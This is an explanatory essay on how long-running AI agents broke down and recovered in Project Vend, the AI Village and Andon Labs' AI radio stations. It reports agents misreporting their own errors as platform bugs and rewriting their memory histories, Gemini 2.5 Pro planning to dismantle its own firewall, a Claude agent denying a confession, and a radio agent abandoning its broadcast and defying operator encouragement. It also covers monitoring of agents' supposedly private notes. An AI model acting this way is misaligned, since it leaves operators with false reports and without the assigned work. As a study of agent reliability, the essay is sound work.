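Anthropic does not report the agent claiming to be human again during the first phase of the project. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart of the shop's finances ends on 17 April, so the published follow-up covers 16 days.

By late August, Andon Labs had tried six models in its seven machines and served more than 500 users. A daily message prompted each agent to reflect on its goals and actions. The agents could also write notes that they were told were private, but the company monitored these notes. Other models scanned the agents' output for misbehaviour. The safety report describes no agent that claimed to be human, but this is weak evidence that nothing similar happened, because the report presents only selected examples and also leaves out the Claudius episode.

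The report does describe other long departures from sensible work. In one shop, two agents ran the daily business and a third was chief executive. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs handled by hand, and its staff didn't respond for a while. The executive agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4, began to write in capitals about a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and the annihilation of its empire, and it filled its records with meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs says that in extreme cases this kind of escalation stops agents from using their tools efficiently. Andon Labs doesn't say how this crisis ended. A reply from the staff would have given the agent new information directly, but the published excerpt stops before any reply.

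Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes a better shop and mentions Claudius's claim to be human only as a past event. Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius had new instructions, a customer database, reminders, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. It also had to follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before making an offer. As a result, it less often made loose promises like the one that had brought the blazer into the conversation.

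Backlund told Latent Space that the second version also split Claudius into parallel branches, giving each Slack thread a more specialised context but sharing some memory between them. An argument with a supplier would then be less likely to affect what the agent told a customer about a delivery, unless it reached the shared memory. The split might have kept the 2025 confusion from spreading, but Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, tools, instructions and memory over the same period, so it is unclear which change helped. The claim to be human may also have been rare enough to disappear by chance.

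A different breakdown recurred in the second phase. Claudius now reported to an executive agent called Seymour Cash, and staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message, an agent celebrated a session of 12 hours and 47 minutes and mentioned 27 notes about it. Petersson guessed that during these hours the context filled up with the agents' own messages instead of news from outside. The agents evidently could return to business, since the shop kept trading, but the chats resumed on other nights. Anthropic says that "more aggressive prompting" eventually dealt with the problem.

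## Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village: three recoveries with outside help

Several people tried and failed to correct Claudius before it stopped claiming to be human. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that has worked in the AI Village since 24 April 2025, was easier to help. People or other agents tried to end one of its breakdowns three times, and each time it seemed to get better, at least for a while. None of these recoveries was spontaneous, but the agent kept running for months afterwards, unlike the simulated shopkeepers, so there is a record of its relapses.

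### The AI Village

Sage, the charity behind AI Digest, started the Village with four agents. By June 2026 it had more than fifteen, running on models from several companies. Each agent has a Google account and keeps its notes from one goal to the next. The agents share a group chat, which the organisers usually split into two rooms. Each agent's context includes recent chat messages, so agents read each other's complaints and corrections before their next action.

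Most agents use their computers by looking at a screenshot and clicking on a point in it, which Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly. Binksmith lists two extra instructions that the organisers give only to Gemini agents, because those agents kept making the same mistakes. The agents must find a button's position with a tool named get_pixel_coords_of_element before clicking on it, and they must never request two tools in one response.

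By late November 2026 the agent had sent 43,181 chat messages and performed 358,414 actions on its computer, according to its AI Digest profile page, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. If it took notes every 40 actions, it would have done so about 9,000 times, so a belief it still held after a year had persisted through a great many rounds of note-taking.

AI Digest publishes a short history of each goal, but language models write these histories and get some things wrong. According to the *AI Village dataset*, AI Digest's public archive of the chat, notes and computer sessions, the models write their summaries without seeing inside the computer sessions, and agents misreport what they have done. Blog posts and corrections by the staff are better evidence where they exist.

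### July 2025: a plea for help

On 26 June 2025 the organisers asked four agents to open online merchandise stores and compete to make the most profit. Soon afterwards they closed the chat to viewers to see how the agents would manage without advice. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of the competition, with corrections from staff.

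Gemini reported several technical failures. It said that the Publish button on Printful, a print-on-demand service, did nothing, that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to proceed, and then that it could no longer reach the folder that held its designs. The staff wrote that Gemini had caused most of these "bugs" itself by clicking on the wrong things or filling in fields incorrectly, and had then blamed the system. But they confirmed that the scaffold's connection to the terminal, the window for typing commands, really had been faulty at one point.

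At 18:08 on 9 July, day 99 of the Village, Gemini reported that Gmail had failed as well. Seven minutes later it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post an article. Carrigan reproduces much of the text in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. Gemini wrote that it could not create a product or contact the administrators, and blamed "a fundamentally broken environment".

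Gemini had already emailed the helpdesk and ignored the staff's reply. Its Printful store had also been open for about six days. As in the Vending-Bench recovery, the agent already had useful information in its inbox, but Gemini appealed to the public instead of going back to it.

In response to the appeal, two people joined the chat on day 100 through a workaround. They were Zak, one of the organisers, and Larissa Schiavo, who leads communications at Eleos, a research group that studies AI welfare. In *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, Carrigan quotes Schiavo's account of the conversation. She greeted the agent at 11:01 a.m. California time, just after the agents had come online, but it kept checking its email. At 11:11 she reminded it that two humans wanted to help, and it replied that it was waiting for instructions and that its terminal was working again. When she asked how it was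 feeling, it said at 11:13 that it was relieved about the terminal, anxious about the lost time and ready to follow their lead.

At 11:22 Zak told Gemini that its computer was not broken. Gemini had been using the coordinates tool incorrectly and clicking on the wrong things. Its system was then fully restarted. Gemini uploaded its T-shirt about a day later, and by the end of the competition it had four orders and a profit of $22.

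By then the terminal worked, two people had encouraged the agent, one of them had explained its mistake, and its computer had restarted. The order of events hints at which of these mattered. The terminal was working before the diagnosis and the restart, yet Gemini was still waiting two minutes later, so a repaired terminal and a friendly greeting had not been enough to get it back to work. Gemini may, however, have been sensibly waiting for the two people who had just offered to help. The diagnosis addressed the cause of most of the failures. A restart might close a stray program, but it would not make the agent click more accurately.

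The effect of the encouragement is harder to judge. According to TechCrunch's *Microsoft AI chief says it’s ‘dangerous’ to study AI consciousness* (2025), Schiavo told the agent things like "You can do it!" while the other person gave instructions, and the agent already had the tools it needed. The kind words may have given the model something other than despair to continue, much as a story may have done for the vending agent. Consistent with this, Shoshannah Tekofsky, who works on the Village, said in the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* that Gemini had trouble with its screen, concluded that it was trapped and fell into "a fairly dramatic persona". But the pep talk and the diagnosis came in the same conversation, so nobody can tell whether the diagnosis alone would have worked as well.

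Gemini's statements about its feelings don't settle this either. Schiavo warned that "model self-reports are not to be taken at face value". She compared interviews with models to photographs from the 1820s, which took hours to expose and came out blotchy but were better than nothing. She also doubted that "help me" meant the same from Gemini as from a person. A person who asks for help has a body and feels frustration, whereas the model may simply have learned in training that writing "help me" often leads someone to step in and improve the result. If so, the plea may have been a tactic rather than a sign of pain, and the expression of relief at 11:13 is weak evidence that any distress had eased.

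The diagnosis changed Gemini's behaviour more than its beliefs. In its account of the competition, Gemini accepted that its own misclicks had got it stuck. But it still described the earlier failures as bugs, complained of more bugs on other platforms and offered to donate its profit to a browser stability project. Almost a year later, the organisers were still reminding Gemini agents in every prompt to use the coordinates tool.

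### October 2025: other agents interrupt its loops

From 29 September to 3 October 2025, the agents' goal was to give each other therapy for recurring problems. AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, a history written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes how they began by naming their own bad habits. Gemini admitted that it diagnosed platform bugs when it should have looked for a way around them. Grok 4, a model from xAI, said it tended to keep retrying failed workarounds.

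Within an hour and a half, Grok 4 was doing just that. It pressed Enter more than 20 times, and it failed the same way each time. Claude Opus 4.1 told it in capitals that it was in a loop and should click the Go button, and gave the button's coordinates. Three minutes later, Grok 4 had stopped and was calling the episode "a classic persistence loop".

The next day, Gemini announced in the chat 11 times in 17 minutes that it was waiting for GPT-5. Opus 4.1 asked, "What simple, immediate action could you take instead of waiting?" Gemini thanked it, agreed that it had been stuck, and stopped waiting.

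An observer noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was repeating itself, said so and directed it to something else, and the same happened with Grok 4. Grok 4's observer told it exactly where on the screen to click, while Gemini's only asked a question. Both agents changed course almost at once but later relapsed, and Grok 4 repeated the pattern dozens of times over the following days. Researchers have since tested similar outside monitors in controlled experiments.

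Gemini seems to have done better. By the end of the week it was staying silent for long periods, over 100 minutes on 2 October and over 175 minutes the next day. Carrigan, who was watching, remembers it reporting something like "calm and determined silence" in situations where it had panicked before. It also lapsed several times, repeatedly announcing that it was waiting silently.

This silence may not have been productive, although the history calls it that. The history counts 15 agent hours over the five days, or three hours a day, so a silence of 175 minutes lasted almost the entire working day. The model that wrote the history could see the chat but not the computer sessions, so it could not tell whether a silent agent was working or doing nothing. Gemini had stopped flooding the chat, but that is a recovery only if it was also getting something done.

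Part of the problem was the agents' choice of tool. Tekofsky mentioned that they have a way to wait without writing anything, but often don't seem to notice it and instead send message after message promising to be quiet. A reminder can get an agent to use the waiting tool for the moment, but once the reminder leaves the context, the agent needs another one unless it has saved the lesson in its notes and acts on it.

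Recognising the loop is not enough to end it. The profile page quotes one of Gemini's many later waiting messages: "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by the outside observers Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes another failed attempt, after which Gemini wrote that the compulsion could turn even its attempts to correct itself into further failures. Gemini models have also repeated themselves outside the Village. TechCrunch mentions a coding task in which one wrote "I am a disgrace" more than 500 times.

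A message from outside doesn't always work either. In June 2026 the Village's automatic system told DeepSeek-V3.2 that it seemed to be idling and asked it to take action on its goal. This was close to what Opus 4.1 had asked Gemini, but AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that the system had to send the message six times in four days.

### A correction in December

Gemini went on blaming its computer. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it invented names for its troubles, such as "the Paperclip-Labyrinth", and once led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. Some complaints in the Village were justified, which makes the habit of blaming tools harder to correct. During the therapy week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent over 140 minutes failing to type into a shared document before it discovered that typing worked in new documents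 but not in that one.

On 9 December 2025 (day 252), Binksmith told the agents that most of their problems were user error. Gemini recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation" and described all the named failures in its catalogue as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

By mid-February, Gemini was blaming the software again. On the last day of a chess tournament, it asked the helpdesk to fix "game-breaking bugs". The staff told it to do its best with workarounds, since the tournament was nearly over. Gemini accused them of not taking its report seriously, withdrew, and took on the role of documenting what it saw as an injustice. Kozobarich and Horwitz don't say whether the December correction was still in its notes. Gemini may have dropped the correction when shortening them, or it may have read it every day and blamed the software anyway.

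Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model in the Village, handled a similar correction differently. It asked for a human volunteer to reproduce its bugs, and the volunteer couldn't. The agent then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through careful testing, and left out Binksmith's message. Like Claudius, it corrected the belief that mattered for its task but made up part of the history, in this case who had disproved the bugs.

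### June 2026: the hostile adversary

By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro was blaming an intelligent adversary rather than a faulty computer. It was supposed to be playing a text adventure but kept reporting attacks. It then decided to install Hyphanet, a peer-to-peer network that resists censorship, to publish a manifesto about the attacks. It also kept repeating "the watch is unbroken".

On 22 June Tekofsky gave the whole Village a new goal, "Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!" Her message, which appears in full in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), told Gemini that the staff had noticed it was struggling and that it could ask any other agent for help and let that agent control its computer. She asked the others to support Gemini but to "remain true to what you think is logical and real". Without that request, agents trying to help might have joined the fight against the adversary.

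Fifteen agents turned up. Gemini welcomed them and asked for help getting past the network blockade. AI Village's blog post, written by Tekofsky, describes the conversation that followed. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be mistaken. Gemini announced that it would dismantle its firewall, the software that filters network connections, and two GPT models urged it not to. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried therapeutic language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited half a minute to see how Gemini was reacting, then told it bluntly that there was no adversary. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed a game as a distraction. Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were all ganging up on Gemini and suggested that they wait for an answer.

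When Gemini did answer, it proposed to prove its case with Firestarter, a long-abandoned program for managing firewalls. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but refused to change the firewall rules, and Opus 4.8 also asked Gemini not to use the program. Gemini dropped the plan, reasoning that going ahead would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".

The details of the tests come from the project's history of the day, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.8 and others had been asking Gemini to look at evidence before changing anything. Gemini first ran curl, a command that fetches data from a web address. It then had its package manager simulate an installation, which checks what software is needed and whether it can be fetched, but installs nothing. Both tests succeeded. Gemini wrote that the two results disproved its theory of a network blockade, and added, "I am formally retracting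 my 'hostile adversary' framework."

The history and the blog post agree on the outcome but not on every detail. In the history, Firestarter was already displaying blocked connections, which Opus 4.6 explained as normal for a firewall. In the blog post, the others talked Gemini out of using the program. The blog post doesn't mention curl or the simulated installation, but it says that Gemini followed the others' instructions and then concluded that everything worked. Some evidence besides Gemini's word supports the tests. GPT-5.4 checked the network itself and found that Hyphanet's download page loaded, and Hyphanet was running on Gemini's computer soon afterwards.

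Tekofsky's post puts the recovery at nine minutes, while the history speaks of about three hours and dates the opening message to 16:00. The two probably measure different things. Binksmith gave the agents' working hours that month as 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time, which is 17:00 to 21:00 UTC. The next day's history also quotes an agent choosing its game at 17:01. If Tekofsky posted the goal an hour before the agents came online, the times fit together like this:

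| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:00 | Tekofsky posts the new goal |
| About 17:00 | The agents start work |
| 17:04 | The others tell Gemini that it is not under attack |
| About 17:09 | Gemini has retracted its theory |
| 17:21 | The Hyphanet installer is running |
| 17:36 | Hyphanet is running, with connections to two other computers |
| About 20:00 | Gemini has published a website and a blog on Hyphanet |

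The times for the start of work, the retraction and the last entry are estimates based on the two durations. On this reading, the nine minutes cover the conversation and the tests, and the three hours include everything Gemini later did with Hyphanet.

### Argument, evidence or social pressure

Gemini did not recover through argument alone. The first suggestions that it might be wrong had no visible effect, and it went on to plan an attack on its own firewall. But the others then persuaded it to put off the attack and run some harmless checks first.

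The checks are the obvious candidate for the trigger because they contradicted Gemini's theory, but Gemini had been receiving similar evidence all along. Shortly before, it had searched the web for firewall tools and got a normal page of results, which should have puzzled an agent that believed it was behind a network blockade. Instead, Gemini announced that its search had got past the blockade and inferred that the adversary filtered traffic by keyword. It could have explained a successful download the same way. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly took its supplier's reply as further proof of bad faith.

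The difference may be that the other agents had proposed the checks as tests of the theory. Once Gemini had agreed to find out whether the network was blocked, a success was evidence against a blockade, whereas Gemini could interpret an unplanned success however it liked. Carrigan makes a related point in *When LLMs give each other therapy*, where he argues that the Claude models drew out an assumption Gemini took for granted, so that the group could examine it. He expects sceptics to object that this is all genre talk from the training data, and he accepts that it is. But he thinks the training data explains only how such behaviour became possible, not why it appeared at that moment.

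Social pressure is also a plausible cause, because these agents agree readily. Tekofsky recalled giving an instruction while ten agents were busy with other things, and all ten praised the idea and changed direction at once. According to AI Digest's profile page, other agents asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to do something 450 times, and it agreed 96% of the time. Now fourteen other agents were telling it the same thing, and their official goal was to help it get better. Gemini's wording suggests that this mattered. It worried about being uncooperative, and in its retraction it wrote that the watch was "no longer a solitary one".

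If agreement among the agents was the main cause of the recoveries, it could also have made things worse, because a group can be wrong. A majority happened to be right about Gemini's adversary, but Kozobarich and Horwitz also watched Claude agents gradually adopt Gemini's belief in platform bugs and stop attempting tasks they could have done. Kozobarich describes a game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was the saboteur and then denied having admitted it. Another agent produced the log with the time of the message, but some of the others still began to doubt the log, and the agent that had first spotted the confession apologised.

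But pressure doesn't always work. That same afternoon, DeepSeek-V3.2 offered everyone educational games about censorship roughly forty times, although several agents had told it to stop. Gemini had also resisted the staff over the chess tournament. And Gemini retracted only after the checks, not as soon as the others contradicted it, though the exchange was so short that the order may mean little.

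According to the blog post, Gemini had picked out the most hesitant agents to work with in its private reasoning, which sounds like a search for allies more than for the truth. But Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that the displayed thoughts of Gemini models come from a separate, smaller model that summarises the real ones. They noticed a cheerful, swearing voice in the thoughts that did not match the agent's messages, and what looked like a leaked instruction to the summarising model. If they are right, the thoughts are poor evidence of why Gemini changed its mind.

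Gemini may also have recovered more easily because the others helped it install Hyphanet instead of forbidding it, although several of them typed into the same terminal at once and garbled the commands. Once the program was running, there was no longer a blockade to explain. Gemini could keep its project and its grand style, and it published a site about its retraction called "A New Doctrine". It might have resisted the correction more if it had also had to give up the project.

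Most likely, the group got Gemini to run the checks and treat the results as a test, and the results gave it a reason to retract. One afternoon is not enough to confirm this explanation, but the organisers could test it, because they sometimes start side villages in which agents have fresh memories. They could give copies of Gemini the notes from 22 June, then supply only the arguments, only the suggestion to run the checks, or only a crowd of colleagues who disagree. Outside researchers could use the public dataset to verify what Gemini ran and when the correction entered its notes, but they could not repeat the exact situation, because the dataset leaves out the complete prompts.

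### After the retraction

The correction was in Gemini's notes by the end of the day and still there a week later. The notes are part of every prompt, so the model read the correction before each action. At first sight, the lasting correction is the best evidence in the three episodes that an agent had changed its beliefs as well as its behaviour. Opus 4.8 had given Gemini a version of its own slogan to remember: "Today proved the watch was never under siege."

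The next breakdown came within two days. On 24 June Gemini spent nearly the whole day posting identical calls for help about an error in how its computer handled text. GPT-5.2 passed the message on, and an administrator eventually came. The day's history describes the computer as frozen, so Gemini may have faced a real fault it couldn't fix, as it had with its terminal in 2025. It responded much as it had then, except that it did not blame an adversary.

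Tekofsky reported that Gemini went back to the Village's goals but was no better at them, and now mistook its misclicks for bugs. The correction had removed one explanation for these failures, but they continued, and they seem to come at least partly from a lack of ability. Still needing an explanation, Gemini went back to blaming bugs, as it had in July 2025 before giving that up in December.

It is unclear how long even the narrower correction lasted. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which wrote the profile page in November 2026, says there that the retraction "didn't hold for long". This conflicts with the blog post only if the belief returned within a week, and the page gives no date. The excerpt of Gemini's memory on the page doesn't mention an adversary or the June correction. It mentions "a critical GUI failure" (a failure of the graphical interface) and four failed contributions to a shared software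 project, which Gemini blames on its own overconfidence.

By that time Gemini had written several web serials, one with more than 3,000 chapters, and over 4,400 poems. Opus 4.8 published them and had to correct the numbering, duplicate titles and contradictions in the plots. Gemini still raised false alarms. Twice it misread a list and panicked that all its code repositories had vanished. It also reported that a website's search function was completely broken, then conceded that it had tested the function badly. According to the profile page, Gemini takes such claims back only when someone shows it the logs.

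## Radio agents that repeated themselves for months

Gemini 2.5 Pro remained the same model throughout its troubles in the AI Village, but Andon Labs several times replaced a model on the four internet radio stations it started in December 2025, while the station stayed on air. The new model took over a programme that an older one had shaped for weeks or months, and sometimes continued the same fixation. The stations are therefore a rough test of how much of a breakdown comes from the model and how much from the text it inherits.

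### One prompt for four stations

Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes four stations that each began with $20 and the same prompt. The prompt told the agent to "develop your own radio personality and turn a profit" and added that, as far as it knew, it would broadcast forever. A Claude model ran Thinking Frequencies, a GPT model ran OpenAIR, a Gemini model ran Backlink Broadcast, and a Grok model ran Grok and Roll Radio. The agents bought songs, planned the schedule, wrote the spoken announcements, searched the web for news and looked for sponsors. For the first months, the scaffold was a simple loop in which the agent picked a song, queued it, wrote commentary, checked the social network X and started again.

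The agents had almost no audience until Andon Labs publicised the stations in mid-May, according to Shimabukuro's (2026) summary of a follow-up the company published in July. A confused shopkeeper agent gets emails from customers and suppliers, some of which may contradict it. A DJ agent without listeners mostly reads its own announcements, the titles of its own songs and whatever news it has chosen to look up.

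On radio, a breakdown can also be hard to tell from ordinary work, because human stations repeat slogans, show names and weather reports on purpose, and a DJ may end each link with the same phrase. The repetition on the agents' stations counts as a breakdown because it crowded out nearly everything else for weeks and brought in neither listeners nor money.

### "Stay in the manifest"

The Gemini station has the clearest record, because the dates of its models are known.

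| Dates | Model | What it broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 December | Gemini 3 Pro | Friendly introductions, then disasters paired with pop songs |
| 17 December – 28 April | Gemini 3 Flash | Corporate jargon, then a single template |
| From 30 April | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The old template at first, then complaints of censorship and appeals for tips |

The station was arguably the best of the four in its first week. But within 96 hours Gemini 3 Pro was running short of material, and it began to recount historical disasters and follow each with a cruelly fitting song. It introduced Pitbull and Kesha's "Timber" with an account of the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people. The model's reasoning shows that it chose the song for the line "it's going down".

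Gemini 3 Flash had a different manner and often used phrases such as "structural recalibration" and "sound hierarchy". Its catchphrase, "Stay in the manifest", first appeared on 6 January, twenty days after it took over. The agent was using the phrase 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January. The later figure is about once every six minutes, which on a music station is close to every break between songs.

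The model's weights did not change during those eight days, so the habit must have grown through its input, much of which was its own recent commentary. The growth would then slow only when there were no more breaks to fill.

By February every announcement had the same paragraph structure and sign-off, and the agent rotated through eight show names tied to the time of day, such as "The System Pulse" at 4 a.m. and "The Operational Manifest" at 5 a.m. The agents built and edited their own schedules, so these names were probably stored outside the context. If so, losing old turns could not have ended the repetition, because the agent would have read the word "manifest" in the schedule again each morning even if every earlier announcement was gone.

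The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that this phase lasted 84 days, with the catchphrase in 99% of broadcasts. Counting back 84 days from 28 April gives 3 February, so the template seems to have lasted until the company retired the model. This counts against the idea that an agent will recover by chance if it gets enough attempts. At the mid-January rate of 229 announcements a day, the agent would have made about 19,000 in this period. About 190 of them would have departed from the template, but no different style took hold.

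The pattern weakened after Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Flash, although twelve weeks of random variation had not dislodged it. On its first day, the new model continued the template it had inherited, and the pattern weakened only afterwards. The new model should have dropped the jargon immediately if it had come entirely from Gemini 3 Flash, and should have kept repeating it if the inherited text had fully determined the output. Most likely, the history supplied the phrase and the model determined how strongly it persisted. Once Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a few announcements in its own style, these began to displace the old ones from its context, so each day it had fewer examples of the template to copy.

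The change may have other explanations. The table has a two-day gap between the models, and anything Andon Labs cleared or repaired in that time would look like an effect of the new model. The company was also changing the scaffold around this time.

The station also did not return to the easy conversation of its first week. O'Brien (2026), in *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can't be trusted alone*, reports that when the agent could no longer afford music, it announced "an absolute digital blockade". It said that "corporate algorithms" had cut its supply lines and that the global marketplace had "violently rejected" its two transactions. The purchases apparently did fail, as a listener who had the station on for several hours in May mentions that song buying was broken for a time and that the agent kept talking about it. The agent treated an ordinary obstacle as the work of an enemy, as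 Gemini 2.5 Pro did with its misclicks in the AI Village, and both used the word "blockade". The two models are related, so their family may share this tendency, but two cases are weak evidence.

The same listener found the DJ quite good apart from its habit of mentioning the tip jar in almost every break. Petersson replied as lukaspetersson in *We let AIs run radio stations*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that the habit annoyed the company too, and that it had tried to give the agent "the vibe of a CEO rather than a beggar". Gemini 3.1 Pro had developed this verbal tic within about two weeks, and the operator's instructions had not removed it. The new model still repeated itself, but much less than a template that fills 99% of the commentary, and by the definition used here the station had largely recovered.

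### Two replacements at the Grok station

The Grok station had trouble keeping its announcements separate from the other text it was producing. Mathematical formatting code appeared in the speech, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "Post." Another was "Jab juggernaut! Song: Dylan Lonesome. Yes. Text." In one break the agent read out that it had added notes to the "u f o comedy hour block", gave the block's number and then reported the weather. This sounds like the record of a tool call read aloud as commentary. If such lines went back into the history as examples of what a DJ says, the model would have had less and less basis for distinguishing announcements from other text.

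The weather report became the station's best-known fixation. About every three minutes, the agent said that it was 56 degrees with clear skies. Andon Labs writes that this went on for 84 days straight, which would make some 40,000 repetitions, but that duration doesn't fit the dates its own report gives for the phrase. The Gemini station's template phase also lasted exactly 84 days, so the report may have confused the two cases. The Decoder repeats the number, and *4 AI Models Ran Their Own Radio Stations* (Ducrocq, 2026) rounds it to nearly three months, but both rely on the company's account, so neither is independent confirmation. The phrase clearly lasted a long time, but its exact duration is uncertain, so the case shouldn't be used to compare the two stations' persistence.

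The fixation continued, for however long it lasted, even though the agent could search the web and any forecast would have contradicted a temperature that never changed between day and night. But the agent already had a weather line to read on air, so it didn't need to look one up. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly kept accusing its supplier without checking the storage room again.

When Andon Labs first replaced the model in this condition, the new Grok inherited a history full of catchphrases and continued them, as one would expect if the breakdown lay mostly in the text. This also shows that changing the model does not always end a fixation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, stopped using its predecessor's template after a day. The new Grok may have been more inclined to imitate what it read, or its history may have been more uniform.

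The Decoder reports that after the switch to Grok 4.3 in May, only about 3% of the model's 5,404 messages, or roughly 160, contained any spoken text. These announcements sounded more human than anything the station had broadcast before. The catchphrases mostly disappeared because the model rarely spoke.

It is unclear whether the silence was another fault. In the old loop, writing commentary was one of four regular steps, so a share of 3% would have meant that the agent was neglecting its job. But Andon Labs moved all four stations to the scaffold it uses for its shops, which lets the agents send emails and manage longer tasks in a "back office". Under that scaffold, even a good radio manager might produce many messages that nobody hears. The low share could come from the new model's tendency to talk less, the new scaffold's extra work, or both.

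Within days of the report, listeners found the station stuck again, repeatedly inviting them to "dive into All Blues by Miles Davis". One person was still hearing the line five hours after someone else had first reported it. A listener noticed that the voice and inflection differed slightly each time, so the software was not just replaying one recording, though a fault in the queue might have repeatedly sent the same text to the speech generator. The station's public statistics showed that it had played Darude's "Sandstorm" 228 times in the previous 14 days.

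The loop then seems to have ended after a message from outside. A later visitor heard the agent thank someone for a donation and choose a piece by Bill Evans because the donor had suggested more variety. The change was small, since Evans had played the piano on "All Blues". Petersson knew about the loop and wrote that the station was broken because Grok 4.3 was "not doing so well". He added that the aim was to compare models, not to build the best stations, which makes it less likely that someone quietly fixed the agent but doesn't rule it out. If the donation was the trigger, the recovery resembles those of the looping agents in the AI Village, except that the suggestion came with money, which the prompt had told the agent to earn.

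### From "eternal" to the barricades

Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran Thinking Frequencies over the winter, went through a devotional phase. At its height, the agent used the word "eternal" 3,182 times a day, or once every 27 seconds on average, including the time when music was playing. The prompt given to all the agents told them to broadcast forever, which may have encouraged the theme, but the other stations did not respond to it in this way.

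In January the agent found news that immigration agents had shot and killed a woman named Renee Good in Minneapolis. Its use of "eternal" then fell to 27 times a day, the most abrupt change on any station apart from those that involved a new model. Nobody had sent the news as a remedy, so by the definitions used here it was incidental information and the devotional phase ended spontaneously.

The news from Minneapolis gave the agent a more absorbing subject, which soon took over its broadcasts in turn. It did not correct the agent as the delivery email in Vending-Bench had, because the devotional broadcasts had not depended on a false claim that the report could refute. The agent named the victim on air, condemned the White House and spent what remained of its budget on protest songs. On 23 January it spoke to federal agents directly, telling them, "You still have TIME to refuse orders."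 It introduced Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about refusing to be silent while tear gas filled the streets. Some of the old fervour seems to have carried over, since Ducrocq quotes the agent describing a song by Lucy Dacus as "the sacred work of showing up".

Andon Labs considers the choice of event "probably arbitrary" and thinks that another week's news would have radicalised the agent over something else. The agent's interest in unions, strikes and work-life balance makes this plausible, because it suggests the agent was ready to take up a cause. If the company is right, new information can end a particular fixation without changing the agent's tendency to fixate.

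On 4 March, 40 days after its appeal to federal agents, the agent was still directing listeners to organisations that work for justice in immigration. By then, the January story that prompted this activism had probably left its context. If the agent spoke as often as the Gemini station did in mid-January, it made about 9,000 announcements in those 40 days. At only 50 tokens each, they would total roughly 450,000 tokens, more than twice the 200,000 that Haiku 4.5 can read at once. In that case, the story could have remained only in a note or a summary.

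Several things could have kept the theme going without it. The agent's later broadcasts restated the cause, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's emails had restated its grievance. News about immigration enforcement continued to appear, and an activist DJ would look for it. The protest songs were also in the station's library by then, and would have stayed there even if the scaffold had deleted every old message. An agent with no money left has to choose from the music it owns, so each time it introduced "Get Up, Stand Up" or "Solidarity Forever" it had another opportunity to talk about politics.

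### A message of encouragement

On 4 March the agent also tried to quit. In a long broadcast it said that the system was "designed to keep me performing", that no audience needed the show, and that people would do better to join real organisations. It ended, "This broadcast is over." Earlier it had objected that making anyone work around the clock was inhumane.

The refusal counts as a breakdown because the agent abandoned its task, but the agent was partly right about its situation. It had been broadcasting day and night to almost nobody, and its prompt gave it no reason to expect an end. No fact could have corrected the DJ the way a delivery notice or a bank balance could have corrected the agents in Vending-Bench.

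Andon Labs responded with automatic messages of encouragement. According to The Decoder, the agent treated these as coming from an authority and became more defiant. This makes sense given the text it was continuing, in which it had just described a system that existed to keep it performing and then received a message urging it to perform. In Vending-Bench, Sonnet had similarly treated each reminder as further evidence of a crime. The warm wording may have made the radio agent's reaction worse, since it resembles how a boss in a protest song would answer a worker's complaints about conditions. A practical question, like the one that got Gemini 2.5 Pro to stop waiting for a colleague, might have worked better, but Andon Labs doesn't report a comparison.

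The station has run on Claude Opus 4.7 since April and is apparently more stable, according to The Decoder. In May, however, a listener complained that the agent was easily steered into political subjects and was playing a lot of union protest music with commentary, including the 1931 miners' song "Which Side Are You On?". Perhaps other listeners had asked for it, or perhaps the new model was playing songs that Haiku had bought in the winter. In either case, the agent was doing its job again, presenting songs instead of refusing to broadcast, though part of the old political theme remained.

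### Too many changes at once

These cases suggest that replacing the model is a strong trigger, but the stations were not set up to test this. Each company's models ran only one station, and there were no repeat runs. A Hacker News commenter, jablongo, objected that the differences between the stations could all be noise, the end points of a random walk through topics. Another asked how two separate Claudes would have turned out, but Andon Labs ran only one.

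The objection applies fully to what the agents fixated on. A second Gemini 3 Flash agent might have settled on another catchphrase, and a second Haiku agent might have missed the news from Minneapolis. The objection is weaker against the persistence of the template, because a random walk would probably have drifted away from it within 84 days.

The GPT station is the closest thing to a comparison. It had the same prompt, starting money and lack of an audience, but it did not collapse into repetition. The Decoder puts its vocabulary diversity (different words divided by total words) at 35%, well above the other stations. It mentioned real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Broadcasting endlessly without an audience therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent fixate, but the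 comparison can't show what would have ended the fixation in the agents that did.

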